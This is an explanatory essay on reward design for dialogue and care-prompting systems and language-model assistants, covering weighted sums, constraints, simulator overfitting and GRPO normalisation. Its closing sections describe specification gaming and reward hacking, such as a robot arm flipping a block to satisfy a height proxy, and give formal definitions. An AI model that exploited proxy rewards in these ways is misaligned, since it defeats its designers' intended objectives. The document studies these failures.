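Break-even points help a designer choose a weight only if some weight produces the intended behaviour. A designer can correct a weight of −10 that should have been −30, but no value of the prompt penalty in the 2005 version of COACH could penalise repeated prompts specifically. A designer who mistakes this kind of fault for a wrong weight can keep tuning without ever fixing it.

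### Features that nobody measures

Weights multiply measured features, so two calls with the same features earn the same return under every set of weights. Suppose two callers each answer four questions and receive the right ticket, but one has plenty of time and the other is about to miss a train. Both calls earn 6 points. Doubling the penalty per question reduces both returns to 2, which pushes the system towards shorter calls for everyone, including callers willing to answer another question.

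Paek gives a similar example from airline reservations. A caller buying a ticket is best served by a short call, but a caller comparing prices for a holiday may prefer a long one, so no single penalty per turn suits both. Making the penalty depend on the caller's purpose would require the system to infer that purpose and include it in the state, which may make the state space too large. Paek raises the same concern about rewards that depend on a caller's frustration.

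Some language-model assistants now have separate reward models for emotional responses, which is one way to supply the missing feature. The weight then applies to an estimate of annoyance, so someone who is annoyed but polite may still count as satisfied.

### A compromise that always loses

Even when designers measure everything that matters, a weighted sum may never select the policy they want. Suppose a care home uses one prompting system for two groups of residents whom the system cannot tell apart. Three policies are available, and their scores for the two groups are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The home may well prefer the last, the only one that helps both groups. With a weight of w on the first group and 1 − w on the second, the three returns are

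10w, 10(1 − w) and 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

Either w or 1 − w is at least one half, so under every weighting one of the lopsided policies earns at least 5 and beats the compromise.

On a graph with one group's score on each axis, a weighting defines a set of parallel lines that join points with equal returns. The best policy is the last one that such a line touches as it moves outwards. The straight line between (10, 0) and (0, 10) passes through (5, 5), and (4, 4) lies inside it, so a line moving outwards always touches (10, 0) or (0, 10) after it has passed (4, 4). A compromise scoring (6, 6) would lie outside the line between them and win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

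*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* describes the same difficulty in mining. A mine owner might prefer a site with two minerals, to partly satisfy clients with different interests, even though the site holds too little of each to be the most valuable choice at any prices. The policy at (4, 4) is on the Pareto front, the set of policies for which no other policy does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. Weighted sums can miss such policies, yet *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls weighted sums "by far the most popular" way to combine several goals.

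If the home tosses a coin before each session to choose between the lopsided policies, both groups average 5, which is better than the 4 they get from (4, 4). The survey shows that, in general, mixtures of the policies that weighted sums select can match or beat every other policy on average. A home that cares only about averages and accepts the coin toss therefore loses nothing by ignoring (4, 4). But each resident would get 10 in half of the sessions and nothing in the rest, and the survey notes that choosing a patient's treatment by coin toss may be inappropriate.

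When the two goals concern the same person, alternating between them can work better than compromising at every step. In one of the survey's examples, three actions earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step. With γ = 0.95, always taking the third action gives a discounted return of 20 on each goal, while alternating between the first two gives about 30.8 on one goal and 29.2 on the other.

A weighted sum doesn't reliably produce the even mixture. At equal weights, both lopsided policies and every mixture of them earn 5, so the planner may return any of them. At other weights, one lopsided policy earns the most.

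*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a single reward function can reproduce a ranking of policies by several goals only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum. A single reward function therefore cannot rank policies by their worst score or maximise one goal subject to a limit on another, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy already meets.

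The theorem concerns the whole ranking. A designer can still make any one policy that always takes the same action in the same state optimal, by giving a reward of 0 for the actions it takes and −1 for all others. This would work for (4, 4) if it is such a policy, but the designer would need to know the policy already, and the rewards would no longer measure how well either group fares.

### Actions that must never happen

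Designers sometimes need to prohibit an action, but changing the rewards only expresses a preference. Williams (2008), in *Integrating expert knowledge into POMDP optimization for spoken dialog systems*, observes that a system should obviously never print a ticket before asking for the origin, but that designers have no direct way to tell the optimiser this.

A large enough penalty can sometimes enforce a rule. In the small ticket seller, printing without asking for the origin earns at most 10 minus the penalty, while asking for both cities and then printing the best guess earns at least −12. Any penalty above 22 therefore rules out the forbidden action, provided there is no discounting and the planner is exact. This works because the state records which questions the system has asked and the system fully controls whether it breaks the rule.

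A ticket-selling system cannot fully control whether it sells the wrong ticket, because the speech recogniser may always have misheard. A larger penalty for wrong tickets therefore only makes the system ask more questions, and with an infinite penalty it would never sell a ticket. Very large penalties also allow larger errors in approximate planners. If a planner is accurate to 0.03 per cent of the largest value, a penalty of 10,000 allows errors of 3 points, three times the 1-point penalty for asking a question.

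Williams's solution removes forbidden actions before the optimiser chooses. At each turn, a hand-written controller lists the permitted actions, and the POMDP picks the one with the highest estimated value. Williams built a telephone dialler this way for a directory of 50,000 AT&T employees. On the first turn it could only ask for a name, and it could transfer a call only after trying to confirm the person.

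In simulation, the combined system completed more tasks than the hand-written controller alone. An unrestricted POMDP eventually did about as well, but it needed many more training conversations and its results varied more between runs. The rules therefore seem to have done little harm to performance, though Williams trained and tested the policies on the same simulator.

Rules like these restrict what the system does but cannot guarantee the outcome. The dialler must try to confirm a name, but it can mishear the reply and still transfer the call to the wrong person. A rule can also be too strict. If the system must ask for the origin before printing, a caller who opens with "Boston to Austin" has to answer a needless question. The designer could require only that the origin be known, but the origin is never certain, so someone would have to choose a confidence threshold by hand.

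### Requirements that depend on the past

A Markov reward depends only on the present state and action, so the later version of COACH can penalize prompting twice in a row only if the state records whether the system has just prompted.

Some requirements enlarge the state space more than others. Recording whether the last action was a prompt at most doubles the number of states. A limit of three prompts per session needs a counter with four values. A limit of three prompts in any ten steps needs a record of the previous nine steps, which can multiply the number of states by as much as 2⁹ = 512. Paek adds that a new state variable is a substantial change to a deployed system, because the designer has to compute the whole policy again.

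A preference for reliability can also depend on how much reward the system has already collected, which an ordinary state does not record. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. They prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can in general turn returns into the kind of utility that economists use to model such caution.

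Other requirements concern what must remain possible, such as "a caller must always be able to reach a human operator". A designer can write a reward function for this by listing every state from which the caller cannot reach an operator, but any change to the telephone system may make the list wrong.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markov reward can express some tasks, whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. In one example, an agent on a grid may move in any of four directions as long as it always moves in the same one. If the state contains only the agent's position, no reward function makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

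A prompting system could face a requirement like this. Suppose it may say either "tap" or "faucet", but must use the same word when telling someone to turn the water on and off. If the choice of word doesn't affect what the person does, the returns satisfy

return(tap, tap) + return(faucet, faucet) = return(tap, faucet) + return(faucet, tap)

because both sides contain the same four rewards. The two consistent policies therefore cannot both beat the two inconsistent ones. A designer can get round this by choosing one word in advance, or by recording in the state which word the system used first. Bowling and colleagues report that a simple construction of the state also resolves one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples.

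Abel and colleagues found such tasks even when they generated sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments. Nearly every setting they tried included some sets that no reward function could express. Rewards could express a smaller share when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Given a full description of a finite environment and the task, their algorithms find a suitable reward function or establish that none exists. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but none that works in both, so a designer who tunes a care device for one home may find that no single set of values suits both that home and a second one.

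### Setting a limit instead of a weight

In a constrained MDP, the designer chooses one quantity to maximise and sets limits on others. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) argues that real problems are more often than not easiest to specify with several objectives. For example, a caregiver may be able to set a limit on the number of prompts even if they cannot choose a penalty for each one.

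Policies A, C and B from the telephone example succeed in 90, 94 and 97 per cent of calls and take 4, 6 and 9 turns. Suppose the designer wants the shortest calls that achieve a success rate of at least 95 per cent. A common method starts with some reward for success, called a Lagrange multiplier, and raises it whenever the policy's success rate is below 95 per cent. At a reward of 20 the best policy is A, and between 50 and 100 it is C, both of which fall short. Above 100 the best policy is B, which exceeds 95 per cent, so the algorithm lowers the reward again, and it settles around 100.

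When the weight is exactly 100, B and C both earn 88, so the weight doesn't determine how often to use each. The best solution uses C for two thirds of calls and B for the rest, which gives 95 per cent success in an average of 7 turns. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that some constrained problems have an optimal policy that no weighted sum of the rewards produces. They include the multiplier in the state and keep adjusting it while the system runs. In the telephone example, the system would switch to B when successes fell behind and back to C when they recovered.

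The designer still has to judge whether the limit is sensible, and can use the multiplier to do so. A multiplier of 100 means that, near the limit, each extra successful call takes 100 more turns across all callers. If the designer thinks that is too many, the limit is too strict.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, compared setting weights by hand with setting limits for a simulated video-game character. The character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time. Harder versions also required it to avoid lava and keep up its energy 99 per cent of the time. They tried seven penalties for each requirement. With only the marker requirement, all seven produced policies that met it, and many of these also performed well on the main task. With two requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations produced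 a policy that met both and performed well. With three, none of the 343 did. A finer grid or a better learning algorithm might have found more, so the experiment shows that good weights can be hard to find, not that none exist.

Limits let the researchers specify the behaviour directly as percentages, but they caused two problems. When the researchers set an impossible requirement, never touching the ground, its multiplier kept growing until training collapsed. They prevented this by keeping the multipliers within a fixed total. With five achievable requirements at once, the character met them all but made no progress towards the goal. It succeeded only after the researchers also required it to reach the goal in 99 per cent of attempts.

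A limit on an average does not protect any one person. A system limited to an average of two prompts per session can give ten to one person and none to four others. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) handles stricter limits by keeping a running total in the state and penalising every run that exceeds the limit. An infinite penalty rules out any policy that could exceed it. A system can meet such a limit on prompts, because it controls how many it gives, but it may be unable to guarantee a limit on failed calls.

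### Rules or rewards

Paek suggests that developers who have to change a system's behaviour "may be better off coding heuristics they understand" than adjusting the reward function. Most have little experience with optimisation, so they may accept the default values and later be unable to explain what the system does. Paek expects developers to give up control only if optimised policies reliably beat their own designs, and they would also have to convince their customers.

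The usual reply is that hand-written rules cover few of the situations that arise. A large commercial flow chart covered perhaps 1,000 situations, fewer than the 1,944 states of the toy ticket seller, and that count leaves out the system's varying confidence in what it heard. Paek concedes that writing rules is difficult and slow, and that developers can at least use a computed policy to improve them.

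One rule can cover many situations, so counting situations understates what rules can do. "Try to confirm before transferring" applies to all 50,000 names in the AT&T directory. Rules are much less suited to deciding whether a 0.8 probability of having the right name justifies another question, since the answer depends on the recogniser, the caller's likely replies and the harm of a mistake. In Williams's dialler, the optimiser makes that decision, and rules cover the actions that a designer can confidently permit or forbid.

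This arrangement also partly answers Paek's complaint that developers cannot easily fix a single puzzling action. They can remove the action from the list permitted in that situation without changing the reward values. But if they then recompute the policy, the system may behave differently earlier in the call, because planning depends on which actions will be available later.

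## Values fitted to a simulator or a learning algorithm

When designers tune reward values by hand, they test them with one planner or learning algorithm, one set of program settings and one simulated user. If they later change any of these, the same values may produce worse behaviour even though the intended objective has not changed. This is reward overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data closely but predicts new data badly.

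In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and found that 92 per cent had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They define overfitting using a measure of success separate from the reward function. A reward function is overfit if, by that measure, some alternative does worse with the programs and settings the designer tried but better on average across the wider range in which people might use it.

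### Rankings that do not carry over

To look for overfitting, Booth and colleagues used a version of Singh and colleagues' grid, in which a simulated animal searches for food and water. As before, the animal cannot eat while thirsty, success is measured by the number of steps it spends without hunger, and a reward function assigns one value to each combination of hunger and thirst. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the animal has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. Booth and colleagues allowed nine numbers for each value and dropped the combinations that obviously rewarded the wrong thing, which left 5,196 functions.

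They trained a simple learning program ten times with each function at each of several settings, then ranked the functions by success. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a Kendall correlation of 0.07. This measure is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of functions and −1 if they disagree on every pair, so these two agreed on about 53.5 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the program's estimates, gave a correlation of 0.11.

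One reward function gave 0.1 when the animal was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further runs at each setting, the animal avoided hunger for about 47 steps per episode with a discount factor (γ) of 0.8, but only 6 with γ = 0.99. This is probably because a penalty of 1 at every step adds up to 5 when γ = 0.8 and 100 when γ = 0.99, so the program must learn much larger values before its estimates settle.

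The researchers also compared four learning algorithms, using 107 expert-written functions. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one function, the animal avoided hunger for about 46 steps per episode under DDQN and almost none under A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 28 and 3, so the first gap was partly due to chance, but the difference was still large.

Some of the disagreement between the rankings must also be due to chance, since each score averages only ten runs. The scores count success throughout training, so a reward function that slowly leads to an excellent policy can rank below one that quickly leads to a mediocre policy. These results therefore apply more to learning algorithms than to exact planners.

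### Scoring steps instead of sums

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, more than half of them doctoral students, an hour to train the animal. Each chose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and the ten best results earned a bonus. The participants could have used the measure of success as the reward, giving 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step, because all the available algorithms could learn from it. All but one wrote a more elaborate function, and on average the participants tried about four functions each.

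Sixteen of the 30 (53 per cent) ended with a reward function whose best policy did not perform the task in at least one layout of the grid. The researchers checked this with a planner, so a poor choice of learning algorithm cannot explain it. The best policy performed the task for 25 of the functions when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners.

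One participant chose these values:

| State of the animal | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry only | 0.5 |
| Thirsty only | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 |

When the food is far from the water, the animal's best policy is to stay by the water and never eat, even though the reward values look sensible beside one another. An animal that stays and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty at nearly every step, and by a rough calculation it earns an average of 0.45 per step. Travelling back and forth earns about 0.62 per step if the food is three steps away, but only about 0.39 if it is nine steps away, because the animal usually becomes thirsty before it arrives. The same participant remarked during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the animal would collect it at the water instead of looking for food.

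Booth and colleagues found that 83 per cent of the participants chose rewards by ranking the states, giving the best one the highest number and the worst one the lowest. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate. Ranking states would work if the program maximised only the next reward, but it maximises the sum of rewards, so a mediocre state that the animal can occupy forever may yield more in total than a good one that takes a long walk to reach.

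The study's figure for overfitting is less secure. It covers the 22 participants who tried several functions and chose one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. The researchers tested all of these participants' functions with three standard algorithms and counted a participant as overfitting if a discarded function beat the final one by at least four steps per episode under any of the three. Fifteen of the 22 (68 per cent) met this test. In one case, under DDQN, the animal avoided hunger for about 28 steps per episode with the discarded function and 0.2 with the final one.

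This test is looser than the definition. It makes several comparisons for each participant, so some differences could arise by chance. It also does not require the final choice to be better under the participant's own algorithm and settings, so a participant who just picked a bad function would count as overfitting.

Like Knox, the researchers recommend writing the reward function twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps the program learn.

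### Testing a policy on the simulator that trained it

A system that acts on people can also overfit to its simulated user. Paek calls the common practice of training and testing a policy on the same simulated user "essentially cheating". He cites evidence from *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, 2005).

Three simulated callers were built from 697 recorded conversations between people and four travel-booking systems. The simplest, the bigram model, predicted each reply from the system's last action alone. The Levin model added some of the usual structure of a conversation, such as the chance that a caller who hears a question will answer it. The Pietquin model also gave the caller a goal, a memory and a level of satisfaction. With each simulator, a program learned to book a flight by collecting and confirming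 the origin, destination, date and time. Its reward was 20 for a completed booking and −1 for every turn.

The test gave 25 points for each item filled in and another 25 for each item confirmed, and subtracted 1 point per turn. The policy trained with the bigram model averaged 129.9 when tested on that model, compared with 108.2 for the best hand-written system in the recordings. It averaged only 62.9 on the Pietquin model. The bigram model had learned that callers usually say something after the system mentions a city in passing to confirm it. The policy therefore often did nothing but confirm in this way, and the more realistic simulated callers often said nothing back. The policies trained with the two better models still did well on the bigram model.

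Every learned policy opened the call by asking for all four items at once. At each point, they requested over 90 per cent of the missing items, compared with 24 to 43 per cent for the existing systems. Schatzmann and colleagues point out that real callers would probably misunderstand or hang up, but none of the simulated callers had trouble with several questions at once. Because all three simulators shared this fault, testing on a second one would not have exposed it.

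A designer who saw this behaviour might try to correct it by changing the reward values. Suppose each question beyond the first in a turn carries a penalty of 2. If simulated callers answer every question, the rewards for collecting the four items are as follows.

| Questions per turn | Turns | Reward without the new penalty | Reward with the new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −7 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | −6 |
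| 1 | 4 | −4 | −4 |

The system now asks one question at a time, which looks right but may be inefficient. Suppose real callers can easily answer two questions at once and lose track only when they hear four. With the original values and an accurate simulator, the planner would have asked questions in pairs. The new penalty prevents this, so calls take twice as many turns as necessary.

Schatzmann and colleagues tested policies without a simulator by measuring how closely each recorded conversation followed a learned policy and whether the closer ones scored higher. The correlations between similarity and score were 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for the Levin policy and 0.16 for the bigram policy. The order is plausible, but the correlations are weak, and the recordings contain few conversations in which a system asked for everything at once.

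Realistic simulation is difficult because callers vary, but each is fairly consistent within a call. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006), in *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques*, write that a simulated user should reflect this variety but keep a steady level of expertise, cooperativeness and patience in each conversation. The simulated user also has to be simple enough to learn from limited recordings.

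### COACH with six patients

Paek also warns that a high average reward in simulation does not guarantee that real users would "reward" the system in the same way. A trial of the later version of COACH shows why even a test with real people may not settle this. Six residents of a care home in Toronto, five with moderate dementia and one with severe, washed their hands once each weekday for eight weeks. A caregiver guided them for two weeks, then COACH did for two weeks, and the cycle repeated.

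Before the trial, Hoey and colleagues ran COACH's policy on simulated patients, where its average return was 4.8. A simple hand-written rule scored 4.6, too close to separate the two, and a policy given the patient's true state scored 7.9. In the trial, COACH's average return was 3.82 based on its own belief state and 3.74 based on the judgment of a person who watched the videos. The researchers concluded that the model was fairly good because the policy achieved nearly 80 per cent of its simulated value.

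That percentage depends heavily on one patient, whose average return was 11.77. The other five averaged 2.1, about 45 per cent of the simulated figure.

The comparison also tests only the user model and the sensors, because Hoey and colleagues calculated both returns with the same hand-set reward values. Even if the penalty for a prompt had been far too small, the two returns could still have matched perfectly. Their agreement shows that patients behaved roughly as the model predicted, but not that the policy suited them.

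Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues (2008) reported the clinical results in *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*. They counted how many of the five handwashing steps each patient completed without a caregiver's help and how often a caregiver had to intervene. The table lists these counts beside the returns from the video ratings.

| Patient | Return with COACH | Steps without caregiver's help, before → with COACH | Caregiver interactions per session, before → with COACH |
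|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (severe dementia) | 0.51 | 0.38 → 1.33 | 15.19 → 15.56 |
| 3 | 11.77 | 4.95 → 5.00 | 0.11 → 0 |
| 4 | 3.22 | 4.10 → 5.00 | 1.95 → 0 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 3.60 → 4.53 | 4.10 → 1.33 |
| 6 | 3.41 | 5.00 → 5.00 | 0.15 → 0 |
| 8 | 2.42 | 4.57 → 5.00 | 2.05 → 1.94 |

("Before" combines both periods without COACH. Patients 2 and 7 left the study.)

COACH received the reward for clean hands whether or not it had helped, so the return partly measured the patient's ability. Patient 3 had by far the highest return, but she could already wash her hands almost unaided, so COACH could help her little. Patient 5 had the second-lowest return, yet his need for a caregiver fell more than anyone else's. To measure COACH's benefit using the designer's reward values, one would also have to calculate the returns for sessions without COACH and subtract them.

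For the five patients with moderate dementia, caregiver interactions fell by about 60 per cent. Their performance worsened when the researchers withdrew COACH and recovered when the researchers restored it, which suggests that the patients had not simply learned the task. Six people are too few to predict how others would respond. Patient 8 ignored nearly all of COACH's prompts to use soap and used it only when a caregiver asked, although the study reports that she completed all five steps unaided.

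The study also recorded 152 prompts that patients did not need, slightly more than the 147 they did need. Unneeded prompts sometimes confused or irritated people, and one patient told the machine to shut up. COACH missed only 18 of the patients' errors. A caregiver usually had to help after a miss, but Mihailidis and colleagues observed that misses tended to cause less frustration than unneeded prompts. This observation is relevant to the reward values because they represent how bad one outcome is compared with another, and it could not have come from a return calculated with the existing values.

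A higher penalty would not have fixed the cause of many of the unneeded prompts, and the same may be true of SC's final prompt. Fifty-nine of the 152 told people to use the soap after they had finished washing. The designers had made COACH's belief drift slowly from "finished" back towards "not washed" so that the system could recover if it had wrongly concluded that someone was done. People who took a long time to dry their hands therefore got a prompt to start again. The researchers decided to stop the guidance once the system was confident enough that the person had finished.

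### Language models as users

Assistants that practise on language models run the same risk of fitting their simulated users too closely. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an assistant for writing, coding and mathematics with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The reward for a conversation was

task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's score

where the tokens are those that the user has to read and write, and another language model gives a score from 0 to 1 for qualities such as how engaging the assistant was. The designer chooses λ, the penalty per token. The other weights are all 1, which is also a choice. It makes a correct solution with a judge's score of 0 worth as much as a wrong one with a score of 1, if both conversations are equally long. The length penalty stops at 1 so that it cannot overwhelm the other terms, but once a conversation reaches that limit, making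 it longer loses nothing more.

Wu and colleagues also tested the assistant, which was trained on a simulated user, with 201 real people, who wrote documents with it or with a model without this training. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with the trained assistant, and people spent 10.4 per cent less time.

It does not always do so. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) changed only the simulated user, keeping the starting assistant, learning algorithm and scoring instructions the same. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and the other was the same model after further training on what real people had typed to chatbots. Two other language models scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and their average score was the reward.

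Training on the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score on that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people compared assistants on writing tasks, they preferred it to the untrained version only 50.6 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The assistant trained on the more humanlike simulator won 58.1 per cent of its comparisons with the untrained version. It also scored 88.7 on the role-playing simulator, slightly higher than the assistant trained there. Schatzmann's group had found much the same pattern in 2005, when policies trained on better simulators did well on worse ones, but policies trained on worse simulators did poorly on better ones.

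A larger role-playing model did not produce a significantly better assistant. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person, which fits the finding by Zhou and colleagues that simulated customers are too cooperative. Giving the role-player varied personalities and real opening messages helped but did not close the gap. Training a larger model on human messages did improve the resulting assistant. The assistants were small, with three billion parameters or fewer, so the size of these effects may differ for the systems companies deploy in 2026.

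The results are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues, who used a different simulator, a different reward and a larger assistant. A designer who trained only with the role-playing simulator and then saw no improvement with people could easily have blamed the scoring instructions and rewritten them, even though the same instructions worked with a better simulator. However, participants found the more successful assistant too long-winded for some tasks, which may well call for a change in the reward.

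### What normalisation does to the weights

Even with a perfect simulator, the weights may not affect the learning algorithm in the proportions the designer set, because a weight's influence depends on how much the feature it multiplies varies. In the document tasks of Wu and colleagues, one trained version raised similarity to the target document from 0.322 to 0.368 and the judge's interactivity score from 0.46 to 0.92. If the training reward used those scales, the interactivity score contributed ten times as much to the improvement as similarity did, although both had a weight of 1.

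Many language-model designers, including Suh and colleagues, use an algorithm called GRPO, which adds a further complication. It generates a group of responses to the same request and compares them with one another. From each response's reward it subtracts the group's average, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

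The program makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose it generates four responses to each of two requests, with a reward of 1 for success and −0.05 for each question to the user. A failure is then as bad as 20 questions.

| Request | What the four responses do | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | All succeed, but two of them ask two questions | 1, 1, 0.9, 0.9 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
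| Hard | None asks a question, and two of them fail | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

Asking two questions on the easy request has the same effect on training as failing the hard one, because the designer's ratio holds only within a group. As the assistant improves, more groups will contain only successful responses, so the small penalty for questions will determine more of what it learns.

Adding several rewards before normalising also loses information. Suppose an assistant can earn 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for the right format. In one pair of responses, the better response earns one point and the worse earns none. In another pair, the better response earns both points and the worse again earns none. After normalising, the advantages are +1 and −1 in both pairs, so meeting both requirements counts no more than meeting one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*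 (2024) calls this reward collapse. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn musical scores into programs, notes that a reward with a large spread can also dominate the total, even if the designer gave the others substantial weights.

*GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward separately before adding them. In the example, the response that earns both points then gets an advantage of 2 instead of 1. The method then rescales the totals across a larger batch of responses, which keeps them from growing as designers add rewards but preserves the difference between 1 and 2. In a task where models had to call software tools, the method improved both format and correctness, and correctness kept rising throughout training.

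Normalising each reward separately stops one from dominating just because its values are more spread out, but it also changes what the weights mean. They now apply to standard deviations, as in PARADISE, instead of to successes and questions. Suppose half the responses in a group succeed, which gives success a standard deviation of 0.5, and the number of questions has a standard deviation of 2. With equal weights, a success counts for two standard deviations and a question for half of one, so a success is worth four questions. If the number of questions later varies less and its standard deviation falls to 0.5, a success is worth only one question. To keep it at four, the designer would have to adjust the weights during training or divide each reward by a fixed number chosen in advance.

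## Misspecified rewards and the people they affect

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward function and the intended objective that changes which policies count as best. It can cause a system to treat people badly even when its simulator is accurate and its learning algorithm works.

Some researchers define misspecification differently. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, applies the term whenever the written reward fails to preserve the intended order of preference, even between two bad outputs. For hand tuning, the order of the best outputs matters most, since a planner would return neither of the bad ones. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) calls a reward function misspecified if the resulting policy does not meet the user's expectations, and traces some cases to users' mistaken beliefs about the machine. For example, someone who assumes that a robot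 arm is too weak to hurt anyone will see no need to penalize force.

### One fault, four possible causes

Suppose a telephone ticket seller asks each caller two questions and then sells 12 per cent of callers the wrong ticket. The company would prefer a more careful policy that asks more questions and gets only 4 per cent wrong. With the usual values of +10 for a right ticket, −10 for a wrong one and −1 per question, the two-question policy earns an average reward of 8.8 − 1.2 − 2 = 5.6. The designer needs more information to decide what to change.

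| Finding | Cause |
|---|---|
| The simulator predicted 4 per cent wrong tickets, because simulated callers answer more clearly than real ones. | Wrong user model |
| In an accurate simulator, the careful policy needs three questions and earns 6.2, but the program did not find it. | Failed optimiser |
| With these values, one learning algorithm finds the careful policy and another does not. | Reward overfitting |
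| The careful policy needs four questions and earns 5.2, so the hasty one really is better by the written values. | Misspecified reward |

In the last case, the planner worked correctly but the reward values are wrong. The company would accept two extra questions per call, at one point each, to avoid errors in 8 per cent of calls. It therefore values a right ticket at least 2/0.08 = 25 points above a wrong one, but the current reward values set the difference at 20. The careful policy would score higher with any penalty above 15 for a wrong ticket.

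Reward values can contribute to an optimiser's failure. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a reward function can rank the best output first and still hold back training. For example, if a system earns 2 points on average, the best behaviour earns 8 and a harmful one earns 5, the system may improve only as far as the harmful behaviour and stall there.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use "task specification" broadly enough to include the simulator. In one of their examples, a bug in the simulated physics allowed a robot to hook its legs together and slide along the ground instead of walking. It is more useful for a designer to separate simulator bugs from misspecified rewards, because no change to the reward for walking would fix the physics.

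### Wrong weights, missing features and poor stand-ins

The ticket company's reward function included everything that mattered to the company but weighted it incorrectly, so tuning the weights could fix the problem.

A missing feature is something people care about that the reward function leaves out, and tuning the existing weights may not make up for it. A stand-in is a measurable quantity used in place of what the designer wants. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, which is high when the block sits on another, but the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

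Proxy measures are easy to miss because they usually work until a program maximises them. COACH's penalties for prompts are a proxy for how intrusive people find the prompts. Under the 2005 values, the system loses 8 points for two brief prompts and 7 for one highly detailed prompt. If both approaches worked equally well, it would choose the detailed prompt, even for someone who finds it humiliating to hear the soap described by colour.

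Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, use a similar classification but group omissions and stand-ins together. They put errors of scope in a separate category, in which the designer measures the right thing over too small an area. For example, a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

### Hackable rewards

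How much can a designer safely leave out? Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), gave the question a precise form. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the written reward function, and J₂(π) its expected return under the intended one. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

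Switching from π to π′ then looks like progress by the written values but makes things worse by the intended ones.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. If the written reward gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, it is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner values two clean rooms twice as much as one. If the written reward gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, no such reversal is possible. Ignoring differences in importance can also be harmless or harmful, depending on how large they are. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each never reverses a preference. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same reward scores cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the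 kitchen alone, though the owner values the first at 2.5 and the second at 3.

These cases are safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also act at random, and the written reward again omits only the kitchen. One policy always cleans only the attic. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The first policy has the higher written return (1 versus 0.9), even though its intended return is lower (1 versus 1.9).

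Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any finite MDP where a system may use any policy, including random ones, some change of policy raises expected return under the written reward and lowers it under the intended one, unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies as equal. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Outside those two exceptions, some small shift in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other, and a policy that randomises can make shifts as small as it likes. Such shifts are also possible among policies that are nearly optimal by the written reward, so considering only those policies doesn't remove the problem.

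Every finite set of policies, such as all those that never randomise, has an unhackable reward function that is not just a copy of the intended one, but it may not be the simplification the designer had in mind. An environment with two states and two actions has four policies that never randomise, and rewards can produce 12 of the 24 possible rankings of them. In each of those 12, the designer can treat only one particular pair of policies as equal without making all four equal.

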